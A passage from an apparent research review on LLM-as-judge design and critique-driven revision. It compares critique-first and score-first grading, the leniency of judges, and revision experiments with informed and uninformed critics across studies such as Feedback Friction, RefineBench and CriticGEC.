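| Llama-2-7B, not yet fine-tuned | None | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, not yet fine-tuned | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, not yet fine-tuned | GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Command R, already fine-tuned | None | 90.3% | 73.9% |
| Command R, already fine-tuned | GPT-4 Turbo | 87.1% | 82.5% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the right answer. A good critic made the weak starting model much more accurate, and a bad critic made it less accurate. For Command R, which had already been through further training, even GPT-4's critiques helped only with trick questions, and it did better without critiques on the other four of the paper's five test sets. Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is equivalent to about 40 ordinary human comparisons, but that applies when comparisons are scarce and the starting model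 is still weak.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the critiques. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, the model writes critiques without help from a stronger teacher, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model then learns to produce critique and score together. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which deals with answers about images and video, started from short notes in which human raters explained their scores. Training on those notes brought no significant improvement until the researchers expanded them into fuller explanations.

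Two projects from 2026 ask whether a judge has the right reasons as well as the right verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares the judge's critique with one by a person. If the judge makes four points about the boiler answer, and two of them are among the five that a human critic made, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/5. The combined score is

2 × (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.44.

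*EnGRICH* (2026) splits critiques into single claims for a similar comparison. Its prompt also keeps vague praise and unsupported assertions as claims, so padding stays visible among the judge's better points.

### Why score-first did best in 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the order of critique and score in September 2026, using the critique-first, score-first and verdict-only prompts described earlier. They saved answers that two small models had written to medical and scientific questions during training, then had two judges grade them criterion by criterion. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and GPT-OSS-20B, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI. Combining the two answering models, two judges and two subjects gave eight settings.

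| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The verdict with the majority verdict of three stronger models | Score-first best in 5 of 8 settings |
| Critique–verdict consistency | The explanation with the verdict beside it | Score-first ahead of critique-first in 7 of 8 |
| Repeated-call agreement | Five verdicts on the same answer and criterion | Verdict-only best |
| Decision-rule robustness | Verdicts under strict, neutral and lenient instructions | Score-first best in 7 of 8 |

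On this evidence, Zhang and colleagues conclude that score-first offers the best overall balance. The measures do not all carry the same weight, though.

Accuracy is the one that bears most directly on the question, and there the lead is narrow. The errors also changed in kind. Compared with critique-first, score-first judges recognised more of the criteria that an answer had met and caught fewer of those it had missed. In other words, they were more lenient. Whether leniency raises accuracy depends on how many criteria the answers meet, because

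accuracy = (share met × share of those recognised) + (share missed × share of those caught).

Whether a critique-first or a score-first judge is more accurate can depend on how many of the criteria the answers meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critique-first judge correctly identifies 80 per cent of met criteria and 85 per cent of missed ones, while the score-first judge identifies 86 per cent of met criteria and 77 per cent of missed ones. If the answers meet 70 per cent of the criteria, the score-first judge is more accurate (83.3 per cent against 81.5). If they meet only 30 per cent, the critique-first judge is more accurate (83.5 per cent against 79.7).

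The three stronger models were GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and no person checked their labels. If those labels are too favorable, a judge with the same bias will look accurate.

To measure consistency, GPT-OSS-120B read each explanation and decided whether it supported the verdict. A "false" verdict passed this check if the explanation named at least one requirement that the answer had missed. The check is easy to pass when the explanation is written after the verdict, since the judge can fit it to a decision it has already made. A wrong verdict with a plausible defence counts as consistent, so passing is weak evidence that the score is right. Consistency still matters to anyone who wants to use the critique. If the judge fails the boiler answer on support and then praises its figures, the critique doesn't identify anything for the answering model to fix.

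Five verdicts form ten pairs, and repeated-call agreement is the share of those pairs that match. If four verdicts are "true" and one is "false", six pairs match and the agreement is 0.6. Verdict-only prompts probably did best on this measure because the judge writes almost nothing before its decision. A critique-first judge writes a somewhat different critique each time, and the verdict can change with it. But a judge can also reliably repeat a mistake. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human raters' scores.

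Zhang and colleagues suspect that a wrong critique can mislead a weaker judge into a wrong verdict, which fits the earlier point that writing first helps only if most critiques are sound. Neither of their judges was among the strongest models of 2026, so the advantage of scoring first may not extend to judges that write better critiques. The prompts also differed slightly in more than their order, since the score-first prompt asked for a "brief justification" and the critique-first prompt did not mention length.

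Grading all the criteria in one request had a clearer effect than the order did. It lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings and made repeated verdicts agree less often in seven. Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met when it graded them together, especially those in the first and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. For a judge as small as Qwen2.5-3B, money is probably better spent on separate requests than on a longer critique.

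### Judges that reason before they reply

Explaining first, as older advice recommended, let models such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B reason before giving a score, because they could not reason before starting a reply. Newer models that reason privately can do so whatever the format of the reply.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges in October 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In one task, the judges could see the official answers and decided whether answers to 600 very hard exam questions were correct. The researchers varied the model, the prompt length and the amount of reasoning (low or medium). They measured accuracy and leniency, which they defined as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer.

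| What changed | Average difference in accuracy | Average difference in leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of reasoning | 0.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Length of the prompt | 0.4 points | 18.1 points |
| Model | 1.2 points | 23.2 points |

The judges were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average, and less reasoning made no significant difference to accuracy or leniency. This is some evidence against requiring a long explanation before the score, because if extra private reasoning adds nothing, an extra written critique probably adds little too. But even the low setting allowed some reasoning, and the task needed little of it. A judge that can see the official answer mainly has to decide whether two answers match, and all 60 combinations of prompt, model and effort gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 questions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also used the judges' own verdict as the correct label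 wherever at least 90 per cent of the combinations agreed, and labelled only the remaining 47 questions by hand. This raises the measured accuracy and leaves less room for differences.

The study did not test the effect of asking for a critique separately. Its judges returned only a verdict, and its longest prompt added detailed instructions, principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples all at once. The study can't show how writing a critique first would affect a reasoning judge that has to apply a rubric to an open-ended answer, but it does weaken the usual reason for expecting a large gain.

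The choice of model mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. On the 47 disputed questions, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5 per cent of the time, and their accuracy differed by 12.7 points on average. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that more capable models made better judges, with the clearest improvement between two very small versions of Qwen3. But reliability also depended on the data and the procedure.

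The money that a critique would cost could instead pay for combining several judges. In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated how toxic or how positive sentences were, and averaging three different models' ratings brought them 35 to 37 per cent closer to people's ratings. In *When the Judge Changes*, majority votes helped less because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

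### Whether asking for faults makes a judge harsher

Asking a judge to suggest changes implies that something needs changing, so it might lower the score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a shift of this kind with longer prompts. Passing a wrong answer accounted for 81.3 per cent of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 per cent with the longest, and the share fell for nine of the ten models. The shift is small in absolute terms. At 96.5 per cent accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With the short prompt, it would pass about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones, and with the long prompt it would pass 11 and reject 10. The judge would be just as accurate but would reject about six more right answers. Since the long prompt changed so much at once, it isn't clear that the search for faults caused the shift.

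The pattern of errors showed that Zhang and colleagues' judges that wrote a critique first were stricter than those that scored first. Both prompts asked for a neutral explanation of why the answer did or didn't meet the criterion, so the difference came from writing before deciding, not from an instruction to find faults. A judge that goes through a criterion in writing may be more likely to notice what the answer left out, or to invent an objection.

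Their 0–10 rating prompt did ask for faults, but neither judge simply became stricter than when giving true-or-false verdicts. The small judge became more lenient, giving more credit both where it was deserved and where it wasn't. GPT-OSS-20B gave less credit where it was deserved in all four of its settings, but in three of them it also gave more where it wasn't.

This comparison cannot settle the question either, because the two prompts also differ in scale and order. When the judge gives the score first, only the instruction to list faults could affect it, since the list has not been written yet. The measure of accuracy also changed. A true-or-false verdict is right or wrong, whereas a rating earns partial credit for being close. If the judge gives the boiler answer 3 on support and the stronger models average 5, the agreement is 1 − |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.8. A clean test would keep the judge,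 scale and order fixed and change one sentence, from "explain your verdict" to "say what would have to change for a higher score".

Whether a judge errs by passing faulty answers or by rejecting sound ones matters most in a grading loop. If it passes a faulty answer, the loop stops and the fault remains. If it rejects a sound answer, the answering model has to revise it anyway, using a critique that must describe a fault that isn't there. A change of prompt can therefore leave a judge's accuracy the same but make it a worse guide for revision.

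## Revision experiments in which the critic knows what is missing

An informed critic is given the reference answer, the official score or the rubric's criteria before it writes feedback. Few critics in ordinary use have a reference answer, since a user who had the answer would not need to ask for it. Researchers use informed critics because they make it easier to see where feedback fails. A critic that has the answer will seldom miss a fault or invent one, so the main unknown in the earlier formula for expected gain is whether the answering model can fix the faults. If revision helps little with an informed critic, it is unlikely to help more when the critic has to find the faults unaided. The judge in a commercial grading loop falls between these two cases, since it has the rubric but usually no reference answer.

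### What advice adds to a correct verdict

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five models up to ten attempts at each question. The questions came from nine sets, which included competition mathematics, trivia, science and the multiplication of five-digit numbers. After each wrong attempt, the model saw its earlier answers again, with one of three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Text | What the writer of the feedback saw |
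|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | A fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect | No writer; the official answer decided |
| Self-written | The answering model's analysis of its own mistake | The question, all earlier attempts and feedback, the correct answer and, for some sets, a worked solution |
| Strong-model | An analysis by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini | The same |

The prompt for written feedback asked the critic to say which steps were wrong or how to get to the correct answer, without revealing the answer. If the critic revealed it anyway, a program replaced it with "[masked]". The feedback could still explain most of a solution to the model.

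Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, solved 73.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 26.7 points more than with the bare verdict. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it reached 96.5 per cent, 10.6 points more than with the bare verdict. Llama-3.3 gained 26.7 points on AIME and 6.6 on GPQA, and Llama-4-Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1. Feedback the models wrote themselves generally helped more than the bare verdict and less than GPT-4.1 mini's feedback.

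AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Maverick's gain there was eight more problems solved. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would be certain to find the right one by its fourth attempt. Given only the bare verdict, Maverick reached a surprisingly low 85.9 per cent in ten attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions models often kept returning to one or two options, even after being told that they were wrong. Written advice may therefore have helped on GPQA partly by moving the model off an option it kept repeating.

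Accuracy could not fall in this experiment, because the researchers retried only the answers they knew to be wrong. H, the share of right answers that revision spoils in the earlier formula for revised accuracy, was therefore zero by design. A lucky guess on any attempt also counted as a success. The same conditions applied when the feedback was a bare verdict, so the difference between the kinds of feedback is still informative. But the total rise over ten attempts doesn't show how much accuracy would improve in a loop where the judge must work out for itself which answers are wrong. The same caution applies to *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a model's accuracy rose from 0 to 17 per cent after a much larger model had pointed out its errors and suggested revisions. The test used problems on which the model had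 already failed, so its accuracy could only go up.

Written feedback can also help less than a correct verdict. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) compared correct verdicts with written feedback from another model, using GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini as each other's critics. GPT-5 mini reached 94.4 per cent on one benchmark with GPT-5's feedback and 93.0 per cent with correct verdicts alone. But where GPT-5 mini was too weak at the task to be a reliable critic, GPT-5 reached 74.5 per cent with GPT-5 mini's feedback, against 82.8 per cent with correct verdicts. The advantage of written feedback in *Feedback Friction* therefore depends on the critic having the answer.

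### How much comes from seeing the criteria

When a question has no single right answer, an informed critic usually works from a rubric. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including Californian bar exam questions, Korean university essay questions and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the exams, but most were drafted by language models from reference answers and corrected by the researchers. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and in a check on 100 problems its verdicts matched those of human experts 90 per cent of the time.

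Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. In one condition, it received no feedback and could stop when it found nothing left to improve. In another, it received a list of the items it had failed after each round. In a third, run on only two of the models, it received the whole checklist with no indication of which items it had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems passed. The last three columns give the result after the final revision.

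| Model | First answer | No feedback | Whole checklist, no verdicts | Failed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not tested | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not tested | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | not tested | 30.1 |

Without feedback, even the best model gained only 1.8 points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote 69.7 per cent less reasoning after its first answer and mostly confirmed what it had already written. Law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback.

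When told which items they had failed, most large models came close to a perfect score, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 81.7 per cent of the problems after a single revision. GPT-5 did less well than several older models, perhaps because Lee and colleagues capped replies at 10,000 tokens and this cut some of its replies short. It passed more problems at the first attempt than any model except Gemini 2.5 Pro but satisfied only 53.4 per cent of the individual items, a pattern that missing or unfinished replies would produce.

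Most of this gain did not require a judge, as the column for the whole checklist shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.4 points higher with the failed items than with no feedback, and seeing the whole checklist was enough to produce 44.5 of those points, or 70 per cent. For Llama-3.1-70B the share was 67 per cent. The rest of the gain came from knowing which items had failed. These shares are rough because they come from only two models, but they suggest that a developer with a good rubric should try showing it to the answering model before paying for a critic.

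In this experiment a program, not a critic, wrote the advice by turning each failed question, "Does the response accurately …?", into an instruction, "The response should accurately …". The revised answer then passed or failed on the same question. The prompt for drafting the checklists asked for items so specific that they could name a piece of knowledge or an intermediate conclusion, so an item could reveal part of the answer. Suppose the boiler rubric included the question, "Does the response say that a new boiler should recover its cost within eight years?" A model that had failed this item would be told to say so, and could pass by adding the sentence without doing the calculation. The 98.4 per cent shows that Claude Opus 4.1 can follow nearly every instruction on a list, but not how much better the answers would look to someone with different criteria.

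Lee and colleagues came closer to answering that question in a further test, where they gave the models feedback on only half of the checklist and kept the other half for grading. The models fixed the faults mentioned in the feedback but still struggled with the others. In the boiler answer, a model told to add a price would probably add one and still not ask how long the homeowner plans to stay in the house.

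A related loop for creative writing has the same weakness. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model wrote a rubric for each request, a review identified the unmet requirements, and the writing model revised its draft until the rubric score reached 0.9. The paper reports higher scores for its six writing models, but the loop used its own rubric to determine when each draft was finished. The models averaged between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions per request, so some gains took far more extra work than others.

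### Keeping the rubric out of the advice

Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure that uses the rubric to direct the feedback without passing on its wording:

1. The answering model writes an answer.
2. The judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and picks one to three codes from a fixed list of eight. It may not write anything else.
3. In a separate request, the judge sees the question, the answer and a standard sentence for each chosen code, but no longer the rubric. It writes concrete feedback.
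4. The answering model receives its answer and the feedback, and writes one revision.
5. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that took no part in the revision, scores the result on each criterion from 0 to 10.

The codes are general enough to fit almost any answer. VERIFY_FACTS asks for a check of factual claims, COVER_ALL_PARTS for a reply to every part of the request, and USE_SUPPORT for an explanation, derivation or concrete evidence. There are 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 ways to choose one, two or three codes from eight. If the order of the codes doesn't matter, the choice therefore carries at most

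log₂(92) ≈ 6.5 bits

from the rubric to the writer of the feedback, far too little to reveal a criterion. For the boiler answer, the judge might pick USE_SUPPORT because the rubric asks for figures. In the next request it would have to notice for itself that the answer promises lower gas bills without giving a saving.

The researchers tried this on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, with two small answering models (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges (GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B). Revising once raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. The answering model never saw any of the rubric, so the gains can't have come from copying it. This makes them better evidence for written advice than the near-perfect scores in *RefineBench*.

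It is still unclear how much of the gain came from criticism. Both judges were much larger than the models they advised, and the prompt encouraged them to identify specific factual and mathematical errors, so they could supply facts that the answering models lacked. That would help a user, but a developer could get the same facts by having the larger model answer the question. Access to the criteria also did not make the two judges equally useful. Both had the same rubric and the same eight codes, but Qwen3-30B's feedback produced a larger gain than GPT-OSS-20B's in every matched comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared the revisions with the first answers and not with revisions made without feedback, so the gains also include any improvement from a second attempt alone.

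### Advice compared with another try

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, did make that comparison. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in all. It swapped a cause with its effect, replaced a name, reversed a logical condition or removed an essential detail. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the feedback, phrased as a user might phrase it. Because it had planted the errors, it had exact information about what was wrong.

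Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with the feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read a description of the correct repair and decided whether the revision had made that repair. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They used another model to remove complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version after the model had given a recipe with meat or dairy.

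| Errors | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| From real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| From real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case. On planted errors, it helped the small model almost four times as much as the large one. The large model, Gemini 3 Flash, had less to gain because it found most of these errors without feedback.

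That seems to conflict with *RefineBench*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly improved without feedback, but the tasks were very different. A planted error is a single fault in an otherwise strong answer, and it often clashes with the text around it, so rereading can reveal it. To pass in *RefineBench*, an answer had to meet about ten separate requirements, many of which the model may never have considered. Results on how well a model corrects its own work are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of fault it had to find.

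The result for planted errors is more reliable than the one for real complaints. People checked a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions and agreed with it closely on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but much less on real complaints (0.24). A real complaint also counted as "fixed" if the revision had simply addressed it, which favours a model that has read the complaint, much as grading by the checklist favours a model that has read the checklist.

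Don-Yehiya and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion about Gemini 3 Flash if they had only asked a judge which revision was better. For the planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8 per cent of comparisons and the one made with feedback in 27.2 per cent, and called the rest ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in the equivalent cases from real conversations. Research that grades revisions by overall preference can therefore miss a corrected error, particularly when the two versions are otherwise good.

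Both of these revisions began from the faulty answer. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested discarding the faulty attempt and starting again in two simulated environments, an online shop called WebShop and a science laboratory called SciWorld. Their system, ECHO, trains an agent and its critic together. The critic reads the task, a record of the agent's attempt, the official scoring rules and the official score, which it is instructed to treat as final. It gives one or two brief suggestions about the agent's general strategy, without mentioning details of the attempt.

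At three stages of training, the researchers had the agent make eight more attempts with critiques and eight without. The table gives the average change in score from the first attempt.

| Environment | Stage of training | Plain retries | Retries with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
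| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

The critiques clearly improved the average attempt. But averages leave out the main advantage of resampling, which is being able to keep the best attempt, so the comparison doesn't show whether an attempt with a critique beats the best of eight attempts without one.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found no such benefit in three small programming models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Starting afresh gave the two smaller models their highest pass rates and did about as well as any other method for the largest. Feedback from running the failed program raised the pass rate by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points respectively over a placebo, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Just showing the two smaller models the failed program lowered their pass rates by 6.1 and 6.9 points compared with a fresh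 start. İşcan's experiments, described earlier, showed the same kind of harm.

What the prompt includes on the next attempt may explain part of the difference. ECHO adds the critique to the original task and leaves out the failed attempt, whereas the programming models had to read their failed program to use the feedback. Li and colleagues also trained their agent to follow critiques, and their critic gave strategic advice, while the programming models got the results of running code. Those differences could also explain the results. Still, a developer could easily test a loop that passes on the critique and drops the draft.

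Zhang and colleagues' study includes the harder comparison, in which a judge picks the best of several fresh answers. The judge read the full rubric, scored each answer from 0 to 100 and kept the highest. The chosen answer beat a single answer by an average of 7.8 points when there were four to choose from and 17.2 points when there were forty. The average quality of the answers stayed about the same, so the whole gain came from choosing by plain score, without anyone writing or following advice.

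The gains from revision range from 1.1 to 22.8 points. The lowest is well below the average gain from picking the best of four answers, and the highest is above the average gain from picking the best of forty. On these figures, neither method is better in general, and the choice depends on the quality of the judge's feedback. Revision needs two answers and two requests to the judge, while the smallest selection test needs four of each. However, the judge that picked the best answer could see the rubric as it scored, while the judge that wrote feedback had only the codes. Feedback from a judge with the rubric might have raised scores more, but it could also have revealed the criteria to the answering model.

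### Why good advice goes unused

The models in *Feedback Friction* did not fix all their errors, even when the feedback was based on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each test, the accuracy a model would have reached by acting on all the sound feedback it received. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

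To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got right. Depending on the test, o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 per cent of these failures to the answering model not using good feedback, and most of the rest to problems with the feedback. Two people labelled a sample, and their labels matched o4-mini's 96 per cent of the time.

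"Failing to use good feedback" covers more than stubbornness. In one of the paper's examples of resistance, Llama-4-Scout had to choose the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution and picked wheat. GPT-4.1 mini identified the error but was not allowed to reveal the answer. It wrote that the revolution started with "a specific cereal" and advised the model to review the historical timeline. Llama-4-Scout chose wheat again. The verdict was a reason to pick something else, but the feedback didn't indicate which cereal was right if the model didn't already know. The rule against revealing answers makes advice on a question of fact nearly useless, while in mathematics the critic can still explain a step.

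Some failures probably reflect a lack of skill. In one test, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers as though they were written in base 16, and none got more than 20 per cent right after ten attempts with feedback. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, both versions of Claude reached nearly perfect accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues tested four other explanations, and none held up:

- Confidence: models that had assigned a high probability to their first answer were no less likely to correct it.
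- Familiarity: on questions about people and things, the popularity of their Wikipedia pages showed no consistent relation to accuracy.
- Length of the solution: problems that took more steps were not noticeably more resistant to feedback.
- The questions themselves: different models got stuck on different ones.

Making the models' output more random with each round had little effect in *Feedback Friction*. The researchers then had the model write 25 answers per round and discarded those that repeated an earlier mistake, which raised accuracy but still left it below the ceiling. A program can discard rejected answers using only the verdict, without understanding the critique. The improvement also fits the evidence that old attempts hold a model back, because every prompt contained the full history of failed answers.

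Training can make a model better at following advice. Early in ECHO's training, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the agent's new attempts dealt with the fault named in the critique about 75 per cent of the time, rising to at least 90 per cent from the middle stage on. The critiques also became more specific. In WebShop, general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent of critiques over the course of training, while comments on precise errors rose from 13 to 42 per cent. When Li and colleagues kept the critic fixed as the agent improved, the agent's final score in SciWorld was 68.6, compared with 82.9 when both kept learning and 79.1 when the agent trained without a critic. They suspect that the fixed critic kept giving advice about faults the agent no longer had, and that the agent followed it anyway.

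## Revision experiments in which the critic must find the faults itself

A critic without an answer key has to decide whether an answer has a fault before it can say how to fix it. The experiments with informed critics mostly skipped this step.

### The early dispute about self-correction

In 2023, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues described *Self-Refine*, a loop in which a single model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, without training or outside help. They reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that accuracy often fell when models reviewed their own reasoning in much the same way.

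The tasks explain much of the disagreement. Most tasks in *Self-Refine*, such as writing conversational replies and making programs easier to read, had no single right answer, and people or other models judged whether the new version was better. Revision barely improved its answers to school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues tested questions with a definite answer. Adding detail will improve most thin replies, but any change to a correct numerical answer makes it wrong.

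The stopping rules differed too. In *Self-Refine*, the loop ended when the model's own feedback found nothing left to fix, or after a fixed number of rounds. As in *Feedback Friction*, some other early experiments on reasoning stopped as soon as an answer matched the official one, so revision could never spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues found that gains of this kind disappeared when the model had to decide for itself when to stop. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and revision corrects a quarter of the wrong answers but spoils a tenth of the right ones. The total rises to 85 if the experiment exempts right answers from revision, and falls to 77 if it doesn't.

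Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CriticEval*, found the same split between kinds of task when they averaged the results of many models:

| Feedback before the revision | Language and chat tasks (rated 1–10 by GPT-4) | Mathematics and code (share correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 14.44% |
| Written by the model itself | 5.48 | 13.01% |
| Corrected by human experts | 7.12 | 43.66% |

Self-written feedback helped a little with translations, summaries and chat, and did slight harm in mathematics and code. GPT-4 drafted the experts' feedback with access to the official answers to the mathematics and code problems. The models could clearly act on good feedback for those problems, so their weakness was in producing it. These models are now old, but in *RefineBench* even the best model of 2025 gained less than two points when revising without being given feedback.

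### What the text adds to a verdict

Since then, researchers have mostly trained a separate critic instead of relying on a prompt. Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese grammar in *CriticGEC*. An answering model tries to correct a sentence. The critic then compares the attempt with the original and looks for three kinds of fault: an error left in place, a change to something that was fine, and a real error fixed in the wrong way. It explains each fault and suggests a change. If it finds none, it writes "The answer is correct" and the loop stops.

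To produce training examples, the researchers gave a larger model the reference corrections and had it write critiques of attempted corrections. They then gave each critique to a small model, Qwen3-8B, and kept it only if that model's revision matched the reference exactly. This left 253,223 examples. Two graduate students checked 200 of them and judged 95 per cent of the suggestions valid. The critic, another copy of Qwen3-8B, was not given the reference corrections in training or in the tests.

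The main comparison used an ordinary Qwen3-8B as the answering model and allowed one revision:

| Feedback | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the first attempt stands | 22.73 | 11.53 | 19.03 |
| Critique by an untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.37 | 8.42 | 15.87 |
| Right/wrong message from the trained critic | 20.05 | 14.12 | 18.50 |
| Full critique from the trained critic | 47.62 | 42.22 | 46.44 |

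Precision is the share of the model's edits that were right, and recall is the share of the necessary edits that it made. F0.5 combines the two and gives precision more weight, because a needless correction does more harm than a missed one:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall).

The right/wrong message came from the same trained critic, with its explanation withheld, so the gap of almost 28 points between the last two rows measures what the explanation added. The message alone made the model try more changes, which raised recall, but more of those changes were wrong. The untrained critic lowered both measures, so its advice must have led the model to undo some good corrections.

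However, the critique text often contained the correction itself. In one training example, it lists which conjunctions to replace and what to put in their place. A critic that knows the right wording can pass it on to a model that doesn't, and the critic's knowledge of grammar can then be mistaken for a benefit of criticism. Chang and colleagues also trained a Qwen3-8B to correct sentences directly, using much the same data and some additional datasets. Without a critic, it scored 52.48, more than the untrained model reached with the full critique. Adding the critic raised its score to 54.46, as recall rose from 39.63 to 46.14 and precision hardly changed.

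The 2-point gain is a better guide than the 27-point gain to how much a critic helps a model that already knows the task. The same pattern held in further rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model without special training, rose from 39.04 after the first critique to 46.27 after the sixth, while the trained model's score only fluctuated after the first.

Chang and colleagues' best system combined repeated rounds with several critiques of the same attempt, and it generated about four times as much text as the trained model alone. It scored 61.69 on the official test. A rival system, EARM, scored 61.29 with a single answer and 65.04 when it picked the best of 16. According to Chang and colleagues, picking from 16 takes more computation. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this is not a proper resampling control, but it shows that drawing more answers can compete with criticism on this task.

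### Reasons, suggestions and rewrites

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnosis from instruction, which the critiques in *CriticGEC* combine. Its model takes a question, an answer and one criterion, and writes four things in a fixed order: a score from 0 to 5, a reason that justifies the score, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. The suggestion has to name an edit and its content, as in the paper's example "insert a step before the final conclusion to apply the non-negativity constraint".

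A separate model writes an average of about eight criteria for each answer. The revision test instead used criteria from the held-out part of the training collection, which GPT-5 had written while it could see the answer. The critic therefore knew which aspect of the answer to examine but had to find what was wrong itself. The questions were mathematical and general reasoning problems, and GPT-5 scored the answer on the same criterion before and after the rewrite.

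The version built on Qwen2.5-7B improved 73.17 per cent of the answers, left 20.11 per cent at the same score and made 6.72 per cent worse. Du and colleagues add the first two figures to get a "non-degradation" rate of 93.28 per cent. That rate means little without the rate of improvement, since a model that returned every answer unchanged would score 100 per cent. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B improved 69.49 per cent of the answers and had a non-degradation rate of 89.24 per cent, so training added about four points to each. Two larger untrained models each did slightly better than the trained one on one measure. Ministral-3-14B improved 73.79 per cent of the answers, and Qwen2.5-32B had a non-degradation rate of 95.68 per cent.

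To find out which fields mattered, Du and colleagues retrained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, without some of them:

| What the model learned to write | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion, rewrite | 73.54% |
| Score, suggestion, rewrite | 60.48% |
| Score, reason, rewrite | 61.57% |
| Rewrite only | 62.35% |

Du and colleagues conclude that diagnosis and edit planning are both crucial. The full version did beat the others by at least 11 points. But if the reason and the suggestion contributed separately, a model that wrote only one of them should have done better than a model that wrote neither, and it did slightly worse. The pattern is hard to explain. Perhaps the reason and the suggestion help only when they appear together, or perhaps the full sequence gave the model more room to work out the rewrite before starting it. Because the same model wrote every field in one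 pass, the experiment is better evidence about written planning than about advice that one model gives another.

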